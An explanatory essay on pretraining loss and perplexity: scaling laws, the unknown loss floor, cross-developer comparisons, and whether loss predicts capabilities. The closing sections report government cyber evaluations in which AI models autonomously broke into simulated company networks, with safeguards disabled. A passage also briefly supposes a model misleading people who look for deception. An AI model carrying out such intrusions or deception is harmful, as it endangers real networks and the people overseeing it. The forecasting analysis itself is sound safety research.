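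A token adds nothing to the loss if the model predicted it with certainty, and makes the loss infinite if the model gave it zero probability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

A fall in loss corresponds to the ratio by which the typical probability a model gives the true next token has risen. If every true token becomes 10% more probable, the loss falls by ln 1.1, or about 0.095, whatever its starting value. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's test text and about 0.76 for a much later model. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%.

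The average loss does not show which predictions improved. In the example, raising the probability of "white" from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.23, and so does raising that of "Snow" from 0.01 to 0.02, even though the first change removes all doubt about the word and the second still leaves a very poor guess. Common tokens also contribute more to the average because there are more of them. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of the most frequent strings account for most of the loss.

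### Predicting well is compressing well

Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains why. Each base-2 logarithm in the table is the smallest number of bits that can encode that token for someone who has the same model, and a method called *arithmetic coding* comes very close to that minimum.

To send "Snow is white", the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. "Snow" gets a stretch of length 0.01. She divides this stretch among the possible second tokens, which leaves 0.002 for "Snow is", and divides again for the third, which leaves 0.001 for the whole sentence. Then she sends a binary number inside the last stretch. Ten binary digits are enough, because such numbers are 1/1,024 apart, which is less than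 0.001. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and finds the tokens whose stretches contain the number.

The message takes ten bits, the sentence's 9.97 bits rounded up, whereas storing the 13 characters takes 104. A practical coder adds a bit or two to mark the end of the message, but this hardly matters in a long text. If the model had assigned the sentence half the probability, the message would have been one bit longer. So the loss, in bits per token, is the length of the compressed file divided by the number of tokens.

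Greene compressed three texts with the standard programs gzip and zstd and with three sizes of the open model Qwen3. He chose the news articles and the papal encyclical because they appeared about a year after the models, so the models could not have memorised them. The figures are in bits per byte, and uncompressed text is 8.

| Text | gzip | zstd | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
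|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news from 2026 | 3.03 | 2.47 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Encyclical of Pope Leo XIV, 2026 | 2.74 | 2.38 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 3.25 | 2.11 | 1.87 |

The receiver also needs the model to decompress the text. The smallest model is 600 megabytes, and adding that to the compressed version of the one-megabyte news sample raises the total to about 4,800 bits per byte of original text. Greene estimates that, with its size included, the model beats zstd only for texts larger than about 2.9 gigabytes.

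The sender can avoid sending the model at all if sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes a passage with it, both train their copies on that passage, and they repeat this with the next one. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses on each passage when it is encoded, or the area under the training curve, plus a small constant for the program. A model that learns faster produces a shorter message, whatever its size.

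### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Each model saw a passage only once, so its loss on new training text was also a fair test of how it did on unseen text. They described the final losses with a formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

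N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the *irreducible loss*, the loss that even an ideal model would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They imply that a developer with Chinchilla's compute should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. This conflicts with the study's two other methods, which gave about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

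Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the conflict to mistakes in the fitting. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading each loss from the colour of its dot. When they fitted the same formula again, they got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>.

This version gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. One of the 2022 authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, since it inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. The early stop also explained the study's narrow error margins. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins this narrow would have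 required about 600,000 training runs.

Both fits are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe ordinary transformers trained on the text of 2022. They still show how loss depends on the way compute is split between model size and data. The table uses the corrected formula. The last row uses the size and amount of training text of Qwen3-4B, as if the formula applied to that model.

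| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters) | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 20 | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Like Qwen3-4B (4 billion) | 9,000 | 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

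The small model takes the most compute to train and ends with the highest loss. Training it on more text would barely lower the loss, because its limited size alone adds 0.22. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers train small models for this long because they are cheap to run afterwards. Training compute is a poor guide to loss for such models.

### How much compute a fall in loss costs

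If developers do balance size and data, we can work out how reducible loss falls with compute. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, C = 6ND. If she makes the model 1% larger, she has to train it on about 1% less text. The size term then falls by about α percent, and the data term rises by about β percent. At the best division these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N<sup>α</sup> = β × B/D<sup>β</sup>

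The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion however much compute she has, so N<sup>α</sup> and D<sup>β</sup> must grow at the same rate. Since the product of N and D grows in proportion to C, this requires N to grow as C<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and D as C<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>. Putting either into its term gives

reducible loss ∝ C<sup>−αβ/(α+β)</sup>.

With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.154</sup>, or 0.70, removing about 30% of what is left. The first increase removes 30% of the original amount, the second 21% and the third 15%.

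Equal falls in loss therefore require very different amounts of compute. To find the factor by which compute must grow for a given fall, we divide the reducible loss before it by the reducible loss after it and raise the result to the power 1/0.154, or about 6.5. The corrected exponents give a power of about 5.6.

| Fall in reducible loss | Compute needed, 2022 exponents | Compute needed, corrected exponents |
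|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 0.3 | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| From 0.3 to 0.2 | 14 times | 9.7 times |
| From 0.2 to 0.1 | about 90 times | 49 times |

Each row shows a fall of 0.1 in loss. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, the fall from 0.4 to 0.3 takes about 16 months with the 2022 exponents, and the fall from 0.2 to 0.1 takes more than three years. A gap stated as a fall in loss can therefore be converted to compute only if the starting loss is also given.

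The compute needed to halve reducible loss is also sensitive to the exponent. For the small modern transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, reducible loss fell as C<sup>−0.093</sup>. At that rate, halving it would take about 1,700 times the compute, compared with 49 times for the corrected Chinchilla exponents. The two studies used different text and estimated the floor separately, which may explain much of the difference. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that such choices, along with the form of the equation and the fitting method, can lead to significantly different conclusions.

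The Chinchilla advice to increase model size and training data together has held up better than the formula's predictions of loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed the advice. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and found that it predicted the losses of larger ones poorly, and did worse the further it extrapolated. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that usually has smaller errors. In one of its tests, the error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, though in another the two were almost equal. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed that the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss curves slightly, so forecasts based on very small models differ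 from those based on larger ones. These errors matter most for forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond today's largest runs.

### The floor is unknown

All these calculations start from the reducible loss, which nobody observes. A tester measures the total loss and subtracts an estimate of E.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss of a predictor that assigns every possible next token its true probability. We can't find these probabilities by counting how often each word follows a given passage, because a passage of more than a few words has usually occurred only once, with one continuation.

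Researchers therefore infer the floor from how the losses level off as models grow. This is difficult because a curve that falls quickly towards a high floor can look almost the same, over the tested range, as one that falls slowly towards a low floor. For example, the two Chinchilla fits predict similar total losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 with the 2022 values and 1.97 with the corrected ones. But the 2022 values put the loss 0.25 above the floor, and the corrected ones only 0.16.

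The disagreement is larger over how much compute a further fall would take. Suppose a model trained on the same kind of text has a loss of 2.0.

| Fit | Floor | Distance above the floor | Compute to reach 1.9 | Compute to reach 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 13 times | 850 times |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 0.183 | 85 times | impossible |

Researchers fitted both formulas to largely the same training runs. One implies that a loss of 1.8 is just under three orders of magnitude of training compute away, and the other implies that no model could reach it.

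The corrected floor still has a standard error of 0.03. With the same exponents, reaching a loss of 1.9 would take about 35 times the compute if the true floor were 0.03 lower, and about 380 times if it were 0.03 higher. An error this small compared with the total loss matters more as models approach the floor, because it grows relative to the loss that remains above the floor.

The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and obtained a floor of about 1.87. The floor depends on how much context the model receives as well, because a word that is hard to guess from the last paragraph may be easy to guess from the whole book. Doubling the context length may therefore lower the floor itself.

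We can avoid some of this uncertainty by using differences in total loss. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 on the same text is 0.1 whatever the floor is. We need to know the floor to convert that fall into compute, or to say what share of the possible improvement is left. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki's post lists the unknown floor and the difficulty of comparing developers among the problems with his proposal.

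### Comparing losses between developers

The loss depends partly on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose that, in the three-token example, another developer's tokenizer splits "white" into "wh" and "ite", and her model gives these pieces probabilities that multiply to the same 0.5. The total for the sentence is still 6.91 nats, but she divides it by four tokens instead of three, so her loss is 1.73 instead of 2.30 even though her model predicts no better.

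Taylor and McCoy's Weighted Perplexity Benchmark corrects for differences between tokenizers by dividing every model's total loss on a text by the same number of tokens, the number a reference tokenizer produces. A model's total loss is its average loss per token multiplied by its own token count. Taylor and McCoy applied the correction to open models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. Llama 3's tokenizer divides the text into 288,768 tokens. Mixtral's produces 13.8% more, so the correction raises Mixtral 8x7B's loss from 1.41 to 1.61 and its perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99.

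The correction is large enough to reverse a ranking. Before correction, Mixtral 8x7B appears clearly better than Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has a perplexity of 4.74. After correction, Gemma's perplexity is 4.90, slightly better than Mixtral's. The same problem can arise when comparing models from one company. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not account for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

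Bits per byte achieves much the same thing without a reference tokenizer, because the number of bytes in a text does not depend on the model. Magnusson and colleagues consider it only a partial remedy and prefer to give every model the same vocabulary. One reason is that a model can usually produce the same text through several sequences of tokens. The standard calculation counts the probability of only one sequence, and the amount of probability it leaves out varies between tokenizers.

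Even after correcting for tokenizers, loss still depends on the choice of text. In Greene's test, the 14-billion-parameter model needed more than three times as many bits per byte for *Finnegans Wake* as for the encyclical. Two companies that each test on their own documents could report very different losses for the same model.

Perplexity can differ even more between texts that seem alike. Magnusson and colleagues report that one model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it in subject. The second figure is worse than guessing, since a model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in their vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 50,000. They warn that such collections can differ because of how people extracted and cleaned the files, regardless of what the papers contain.

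*Contamination* makes a loss look better than it should. If the test text, or a copy of it, was in the training data, the model can partly recall it. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 7.75 for Gopher, a difference of 0.08 in loss. They cautioned that Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data, so it was more likely to have seen the test articles, and they gave more weight to other tests.

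One protection is to measure loss on private text. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to an article from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, OpenAI deliberately excludes such code from its training data. But nobody outside OpenAI can test another model on that code, so the sample is much better suited to comparing OpenAI's models with each other than with Anthropic's. The sample is also narrow and favours models that have trained on more code.

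Magnusson and colleagues designed *Paloma* to make broader and fairer comparisons. It consists of text from 546 domains, including fields of research, internet forums and programming languages, with about 100,000 tokens for most of them. It also sets rules for models that researchers train for the comparison, covering vocabulary, the order of the training data and the treatment of long documents. Cutting documents into short pieces raises the loss because the model has less context. To prevent contamination, the researchers search the training data for paragraphs that also occur in the test and remove every document that contains one. They exempt code, which consists largely of short lines that recur everywhere, because removing every match would discard too much, so the method does not protect a test on public code.

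In one study, researchers trained six models with a billion parameters each that differed only in their training text. The models trained only on general web pages were unusually poor at predicting text from some domains, and in some cases their predictions did not improve consistently with more training. An average over all the text could have hidden these weaknesses.

Ivanov used a simpler design that also works for finished models. He gathered nine sets of text, three each of web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all more recent than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Across 19 open models, losses on the three groups were strongly correlated, while losses on individual sets were less so. This suggests that averaging over several sources gives a fairly stable ranking of models, and that a result from one source should be treated with more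 caution.

Recent text stays useful only until the next generation of models trains on it, so testers have to keep replacing it and work out how losses on the old and new texts correspond. They also need the probability that a base model assigns to each token. Ivanov and Greene could calculate this because the developers of the models they tested had published the weights. For the leading closed models, the companies would have to run a shared test themselves or let an outside evaluator do it.

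## How loss relates to what a model can do

Even if the companies ran a shared test of loss, its results would matter for safety only if loss is related to what models can do. The argument for using loss as a forecast goes like this:

1. Loss falls predictably as developers use more training compute.
2. What a model can do depends on its loss.
3. Therefore, developers can predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

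The scaling formulas support the first premise, at least for a fixed method and a moderate extrapolation. They don't show whether ability depends on loss. Even if it does, the conclusion doesn't follow unless we also know how ability changes at losses no model has reached yet. Water freezes or stays liquid depending on its temperature, but someone who had only seen water between 20°C and 80°C could not work out its freezing point.

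### One scale for models of different sizes

One way to test whether ability depends on loss is to compare a small model trained for a long time with a large model trained briefly to the same loss. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison with OPT, a family of open models from Meta. It uses *checkpoints*, copies saved during training, of six models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six had the same tokenizer and training data, so their losses were directly comparable.

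Xia and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each question followed two solved examples, and the checkpoint's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Perplexity was a better guide to the scores than either model size or training compute. The six models' curves of average accuracy largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity, but separated when plotted against training compute or the number of training tokens. For the same compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, apart from the very smallest, and for the same number of tokens, larger models did better.

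The models also seemed to learn the same things in the same order. After a tenth of its training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's predictions of some tokens had stopped changing, and so had the larger models' predictions of those tokens. These were mostly easy tokens such as prepositions and punctuation. But models with the same perplexity still differed. By combining the predictions of a small and a large model, Xia and colleagues produced passages that became less probable as models grew, although larger models predict ordinary text better. The passages were grammatical but often made little sense.

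For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and did 28 smaller runs on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On 12 tests, models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a checkpoint with a lower loss always scored higher. Published charts for Meta's LLaMA models showed the same pattern, except that the largest LLaMA, early in its training, scored lower than smaller ones at the same loss.

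OPT and LLaMA are old models, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares several ways to get more out of a limited supply of training text. Runs of every kind and size fell on a single curve relating loss on held-out text to task performance. The models were small to medium-sized, so the result does not directly cover the largest models of 2026.

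### Comparing models from different developers

Xia's and Du's main experiments kept the training data fixed, but companies use different data. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore compared 31 public models that differed in training data, tokenizer and design. They measured how many bits per character each base model needed to compress three collections of recent text, each roughly 100 million characters long, and compared these figures with scores on 12 benchmarks, grouped by subject. A correlation of −1 would mean that every model fell exactly on a straight line.

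| Text that the models compressed | Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Knowledge and common sense | −0.94 |
| Code from GitHub | Coding | −0.94 |
| Mathematics papers | Mathematical reasoning | −0.95 |
| Average of all three | Average of all benchmarks | −0.93 |
| Code from GitHub | Knowledge and common sense | −0.83 |
| Web pages | Mathematical reasoning | −0.62 |

The straight line typically missed a model's overall average score by about 3 percentage points. Changing the wording of a test's instructions can shift a score by about as much.

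The correlation was weaker when the text and the test covered different subjects. Scores on some tests were best predicted by compression of a mixture of texts. When models solved mathematical word problems by writing short programs, their scores had a correlation of −0.93 with compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers, compared with −0.73 for code alone and −0.79 for the papers alone. OpenAI's losses on its own code are therefore probably a better guide to programming ability than to skill at deceiving people, for example.

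Some developers' models scored higher on benchmarks than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics results because those models had apparently trained on questions from two of the benchmarks. DeepSeek's coding models also scored much higher than predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected this was because of private training data that resembled the tests, but they couldn't check. Training on such data can apparently raise a model's benchmark scores without making it correspondingly better at predicting ordinary text.

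Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what changes the relation between loss and performance. They measured performance on a task by the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question. This task loss was related to the loss on ordinary text by

L<sub>task</sub> = K × (L<sub>text</sub> − E<sub>text</sub>)<sup>κ</sup> + E<sub>task</sub>.

The two E's are the floors for the text and the task, and K and κ are numbers the researchers fit to the results. If κ is 1, removing a quarter of the reducible loss on text also removes a quarter of the reducible loss on the task. If κ is 2, the same improvement on text removes 44% of the reducible loss on the task.

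In one study, researchers trained models of about 420 million parameters with two designs, the transformer Llama and the non-transformer Mamba, and added published models from other developers. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they examined how one change at a time affected the curve relating loss to task performance. The tokenizer and the design usually had only a small effect, and model size, context length and training settings had little or none. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile dataset moved it slightly. Two models with the same loss should therefore perform about equally well on tasks if they trained on the same data, but otherwise they may not. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls this pattern *perplexity-capability correspondence*.

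The models that Huang and colleagues compared fell close to one line, even though their developers had used different data. One possible explanation is that the large general-purpose models of 2023 had all trained on similar broad mixtures of web text, code and books. If so, the relation could shift as developers rely more on synthetic data and text written by experts, and predictions from an old curve would be inaccurate for new models.

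Several experiments from 2026 found exceptions among models with fairly similar losses:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two designs for very deep transformers. In one comparison, the design with the slightly higher training loss did better on tasks.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems after further training on examples. A lower pretraining loss usually went with better results, but in some comparisons it went with worse ones.
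- *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a standard model of 150 million parameters with seven that trained on altered versions of the same text. All seven were more accurate than the standard model, but the one with the lowest loss came only second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to one or two percentage points.

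None of these experiments used a frontier model, and small models' scores on individual tests vary a lot by chance. The experiments suggest that loss is a good guide to large differences in ability but not to small ones. A regulator could use loss to tell one generation of models from the next, but would have little reason to expect two models whose losses differ by 0.01 to differ in a particular skill.

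### Abilities that appear below a threshold

To forecast what a better model will do, we have to extend the curve of ability against loss beyond existing models. Even if the curve is reliable for those models, extending it is risky if an ability can appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extrapolating from the smaller models would fail to predict such an ability.

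Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. In their experiment, scores on eight of the 12 tests improved steadily from the start of training. The other four were two collections of exam questions, one of them the English benchmark MMLU, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, models did no better than chance (about 25% on MMLU, whose questions have four options) until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

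A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in model size. When models train on the same amount of text, larger ones reach a lower loss, so only those above a certain size get below a loss of 2.2. A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. This helps explain why LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3 on MMLU despite being less than a tenth of the size and taking less compute to train. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to more training tokens and better filtering of the data.

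In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave a different explanation of sudden abilities. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the jumps come from nonlinear or all-or-nothing measures of success, not from a fundamental change in the models. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, its chance of getting the whole number right rises from 0.1% to 3% and then to 35%. The second increase in the test score is much larger than the first, although accuracy on each digit rose by 20 percentage points both times.

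To check this explanation, Du and colleagues scored the exam questions again with two continuous measures. One was the average probability the model gave the correct option. The other was the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Guessing 25% for each of four options gives a Brier score of 0.75. The models' Brier scores changed somewhat at higher losses, but on both measures the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On these tests, at least, all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the threshold.

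Xia and colleagues found something that seems to contradict this. Six of their tasks showed a "breakthrough", with accuracy rising steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1. But when they followed these tasks over the course of training, instead of comparing only finished models, accuracy grew smoothly. (The two thresholds come from different texts and tokenizers, so their closeness may be a coincidence.)

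The two findings are compatible if an ability stays at chance for a while and then improves gradually. A forecast can go wrong even without a sudden jump. Someone who had only seen models with losses above 2.2 would have MMLU scores near 25%, and could not tell from them whether improvement would begin at 2.2, at 1.9 or never. Huang's straight line does not help, because that study deliberately excluded models too weak to have acquired the abilities it tested, so the line describes only the part of the curve after the threshold. The line also has an upper end. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, average accuracy had already passed 80%, and the differences between models were becoming hard to see.

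More sensitive measures can give some warning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions fell along a smooth curve, even for a model that never beat chance on the questions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses a similar measure for mathematics, trivia and coding tests on which its models scored close to zero. Such measures show that the correct answer is becoming more probable, but not when the model will start choosing it.

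### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. The table below shows three imaginary models answering the same question. Each model chooses the option it gives the highest probability, and the remaining probability goes to text outside the options.

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the best wrong option | Loss on the right option | Score |
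|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.030 | 3.91 | 0 |
| B | 0.040 | 0.050 | 3.22 | 0 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.045 | 3.00 | 1 |

The loss on the right option falls by 0.69 from A to B, but the score does not change. The loss falls by only 0.22 from B to C, yet the model's answer changes from wrong to right. Averaging over thousands of questions makes the score smoother, but the score still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the right option does not measure.

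Xia and colleagues saw this in real models. For most of training, right and wrong options both became more probable as the models learned what kind of text an answer is. Accuracy improved when their probabilities began to diverge. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schaeffer and others for the general point that the several steps needed to calculate accuracy from a model's probabilities weaken accuracy's statistical relation to compute.

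*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss to find out how often forecasts of this kind could work. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

In the other 61% of cases, ability may still depend on loss, but not linearly. A forecaster could use a curve if she knew its shape before seeing the larger models. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists several shapes that researchers have found. Some abilities appear late, some get worse as models grow, and some get worse and then recover. The paper concludes that choosing the measure carefully can reduce this irregularity but cannot eliminate it.

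Lourie's result is compatible with Huang's correlation of −0.93 because the two studies tested different things. Huang and colleagues fitted a line through existing models and mostly averaged over several benchmarks, whereas Lourie and colleagues studied whether results at smaller scales can predict performance on individual tasks at larger ones. It is much easier to place a model among others of similar ability than to predict what a model more capable than all of them will do. Forecasting dangerous abilities is a problem of the harder kind, since it concerns particular skills that existing models lack.

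### Confidence and accuracy

Loss also depends on how confident a model is. Among several wrong predictions, the worst for the loss are those the model was most sure about. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If a is the share of questions it gets right, then

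loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c).

The table applies the formula to four imaginary models.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 0.54 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.55 |
| D | 77% | 80% | 0.54 |

Model B is more accurate than A but has a much higher loss, because it assigns almost all the probability to its chosen answer even when that answer is wrong. At that level of confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 88% to match A's loss. A company choosing between C and D by loss alone would choose D, which has a slightly lower loss although its accuracy is 13 percentage points lower.

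Because loss is averaged over tokens, it can also be close to zero when a model gets an important token wrong. If a model gives a probability of 1% to one token in a passage of 1,000 and predicts all the others with certainty, its loss on the passage is 4.6 ÷ 1,000, or less than 0.005. That one token could be the digit that makes a calculation wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model can copy some endless string of bits with near certainty, however much of it we supply, then there are other long strings that it copies incorrectly with a loss close to zero.

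They illustrated the proof with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. One string was all 0s, and the other was all 0s except for a final 1. As the strings grew towards 1,000 bits, the model became very unlikely to copy the final 1, while its losses on the two strings came closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop early.

They also trained a transformer to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, loss and score had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss reliably scored better. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was +0.31, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst losses.

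These tasks are artificial, so the figures are not estimates for a frontier model. On familiar inputs, loss worked about as well as it did for Huang and colleagues, but relying on it is dangerous in situations unlike the test text. A model may well be in such a situation when it breaks into an unfamiliar computer system or misleads people who are actively looking for deception.

### Small gains over many steps

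Ability can rise steeply even where loss is a good guide and every underlying skill improves smoothly, because many important tasks have many steps. If a task has 100 steps, each with the same chance of success, and a single mistake ruins it, the chance of completing the task is the chance of success per step raised to the power of 100.

| Success per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole task |
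|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30 | 5% |
| 99% | 10 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

The model goes from almost always failing the long task to usually completing it, while its score on a benchmark of single steps would rise only from 97% to 99.5%. On the benchmark, that would look like the last small improvement on a test that models have nearly mastered.

This example complicates the debate about emergent abilities. Counting only complete successes is the kind of nonlinear measure that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for apparent jumps. But in tasks like this, only the complete task does the harm, so a model that gets 97 of 100 necessary steps right still does none. The jump comes from the measure, but it has real consequences.

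Cyberattacks have this structure. The UK government's AI Security Institute built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, with 32 steps from first exploration to full control. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

If all the steps were equally hard, a success rate of 30% on the whole attack would imply that the model succeeded at about 96.3% of them. It would then complete 18 steps on average before its first failure. The institute observed 22, which is fairly close given that there were only ten attempts. On the same assumption, a model that succeeded at 99% of steps would finish the attack 72% of the time.

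Real tasks differ from this calculation. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes doesn't need to be nearly perfect at every step. Other tasks contain one step that is much harder than the rest, so progress on the easy steps hardly helps. An attacker may also be able to try many times. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. If failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, the model becomes dangerous well before it becomes reliable.

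### The Zero Energy test

A test by the same institute in late 2026 shows how steeply a dangerous ability can rise. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated company network, with stronger security and no weakness planted for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every run they completed, without human help.

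*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

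The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a real, well-defended company would be harder, but going from never succeeding to always succeeding is still a very large change.

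Many small improvements could produce this pattern. If the attack took 100 equally hard steps, a model with a 97% success rate per step would have about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and one with a 99.9% success rate per step would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding 11 times out of 11. Results on other tests fit this explanation, because they improved without jumping from 0% to 100%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models and finds that average success on complete attack workflows rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

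But GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked a skill that the attack required. Constantin reports that the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. If a skill was missing, the attack would resemble the exam questions of Du and colleagues, where models have no success until they cross some threshold. The published success rates are consistent with both explanations. A record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in each attempt would help, because it was probably missing a skill if it always stopped at the same point and making occasional mistakes if it failed at scattered points.

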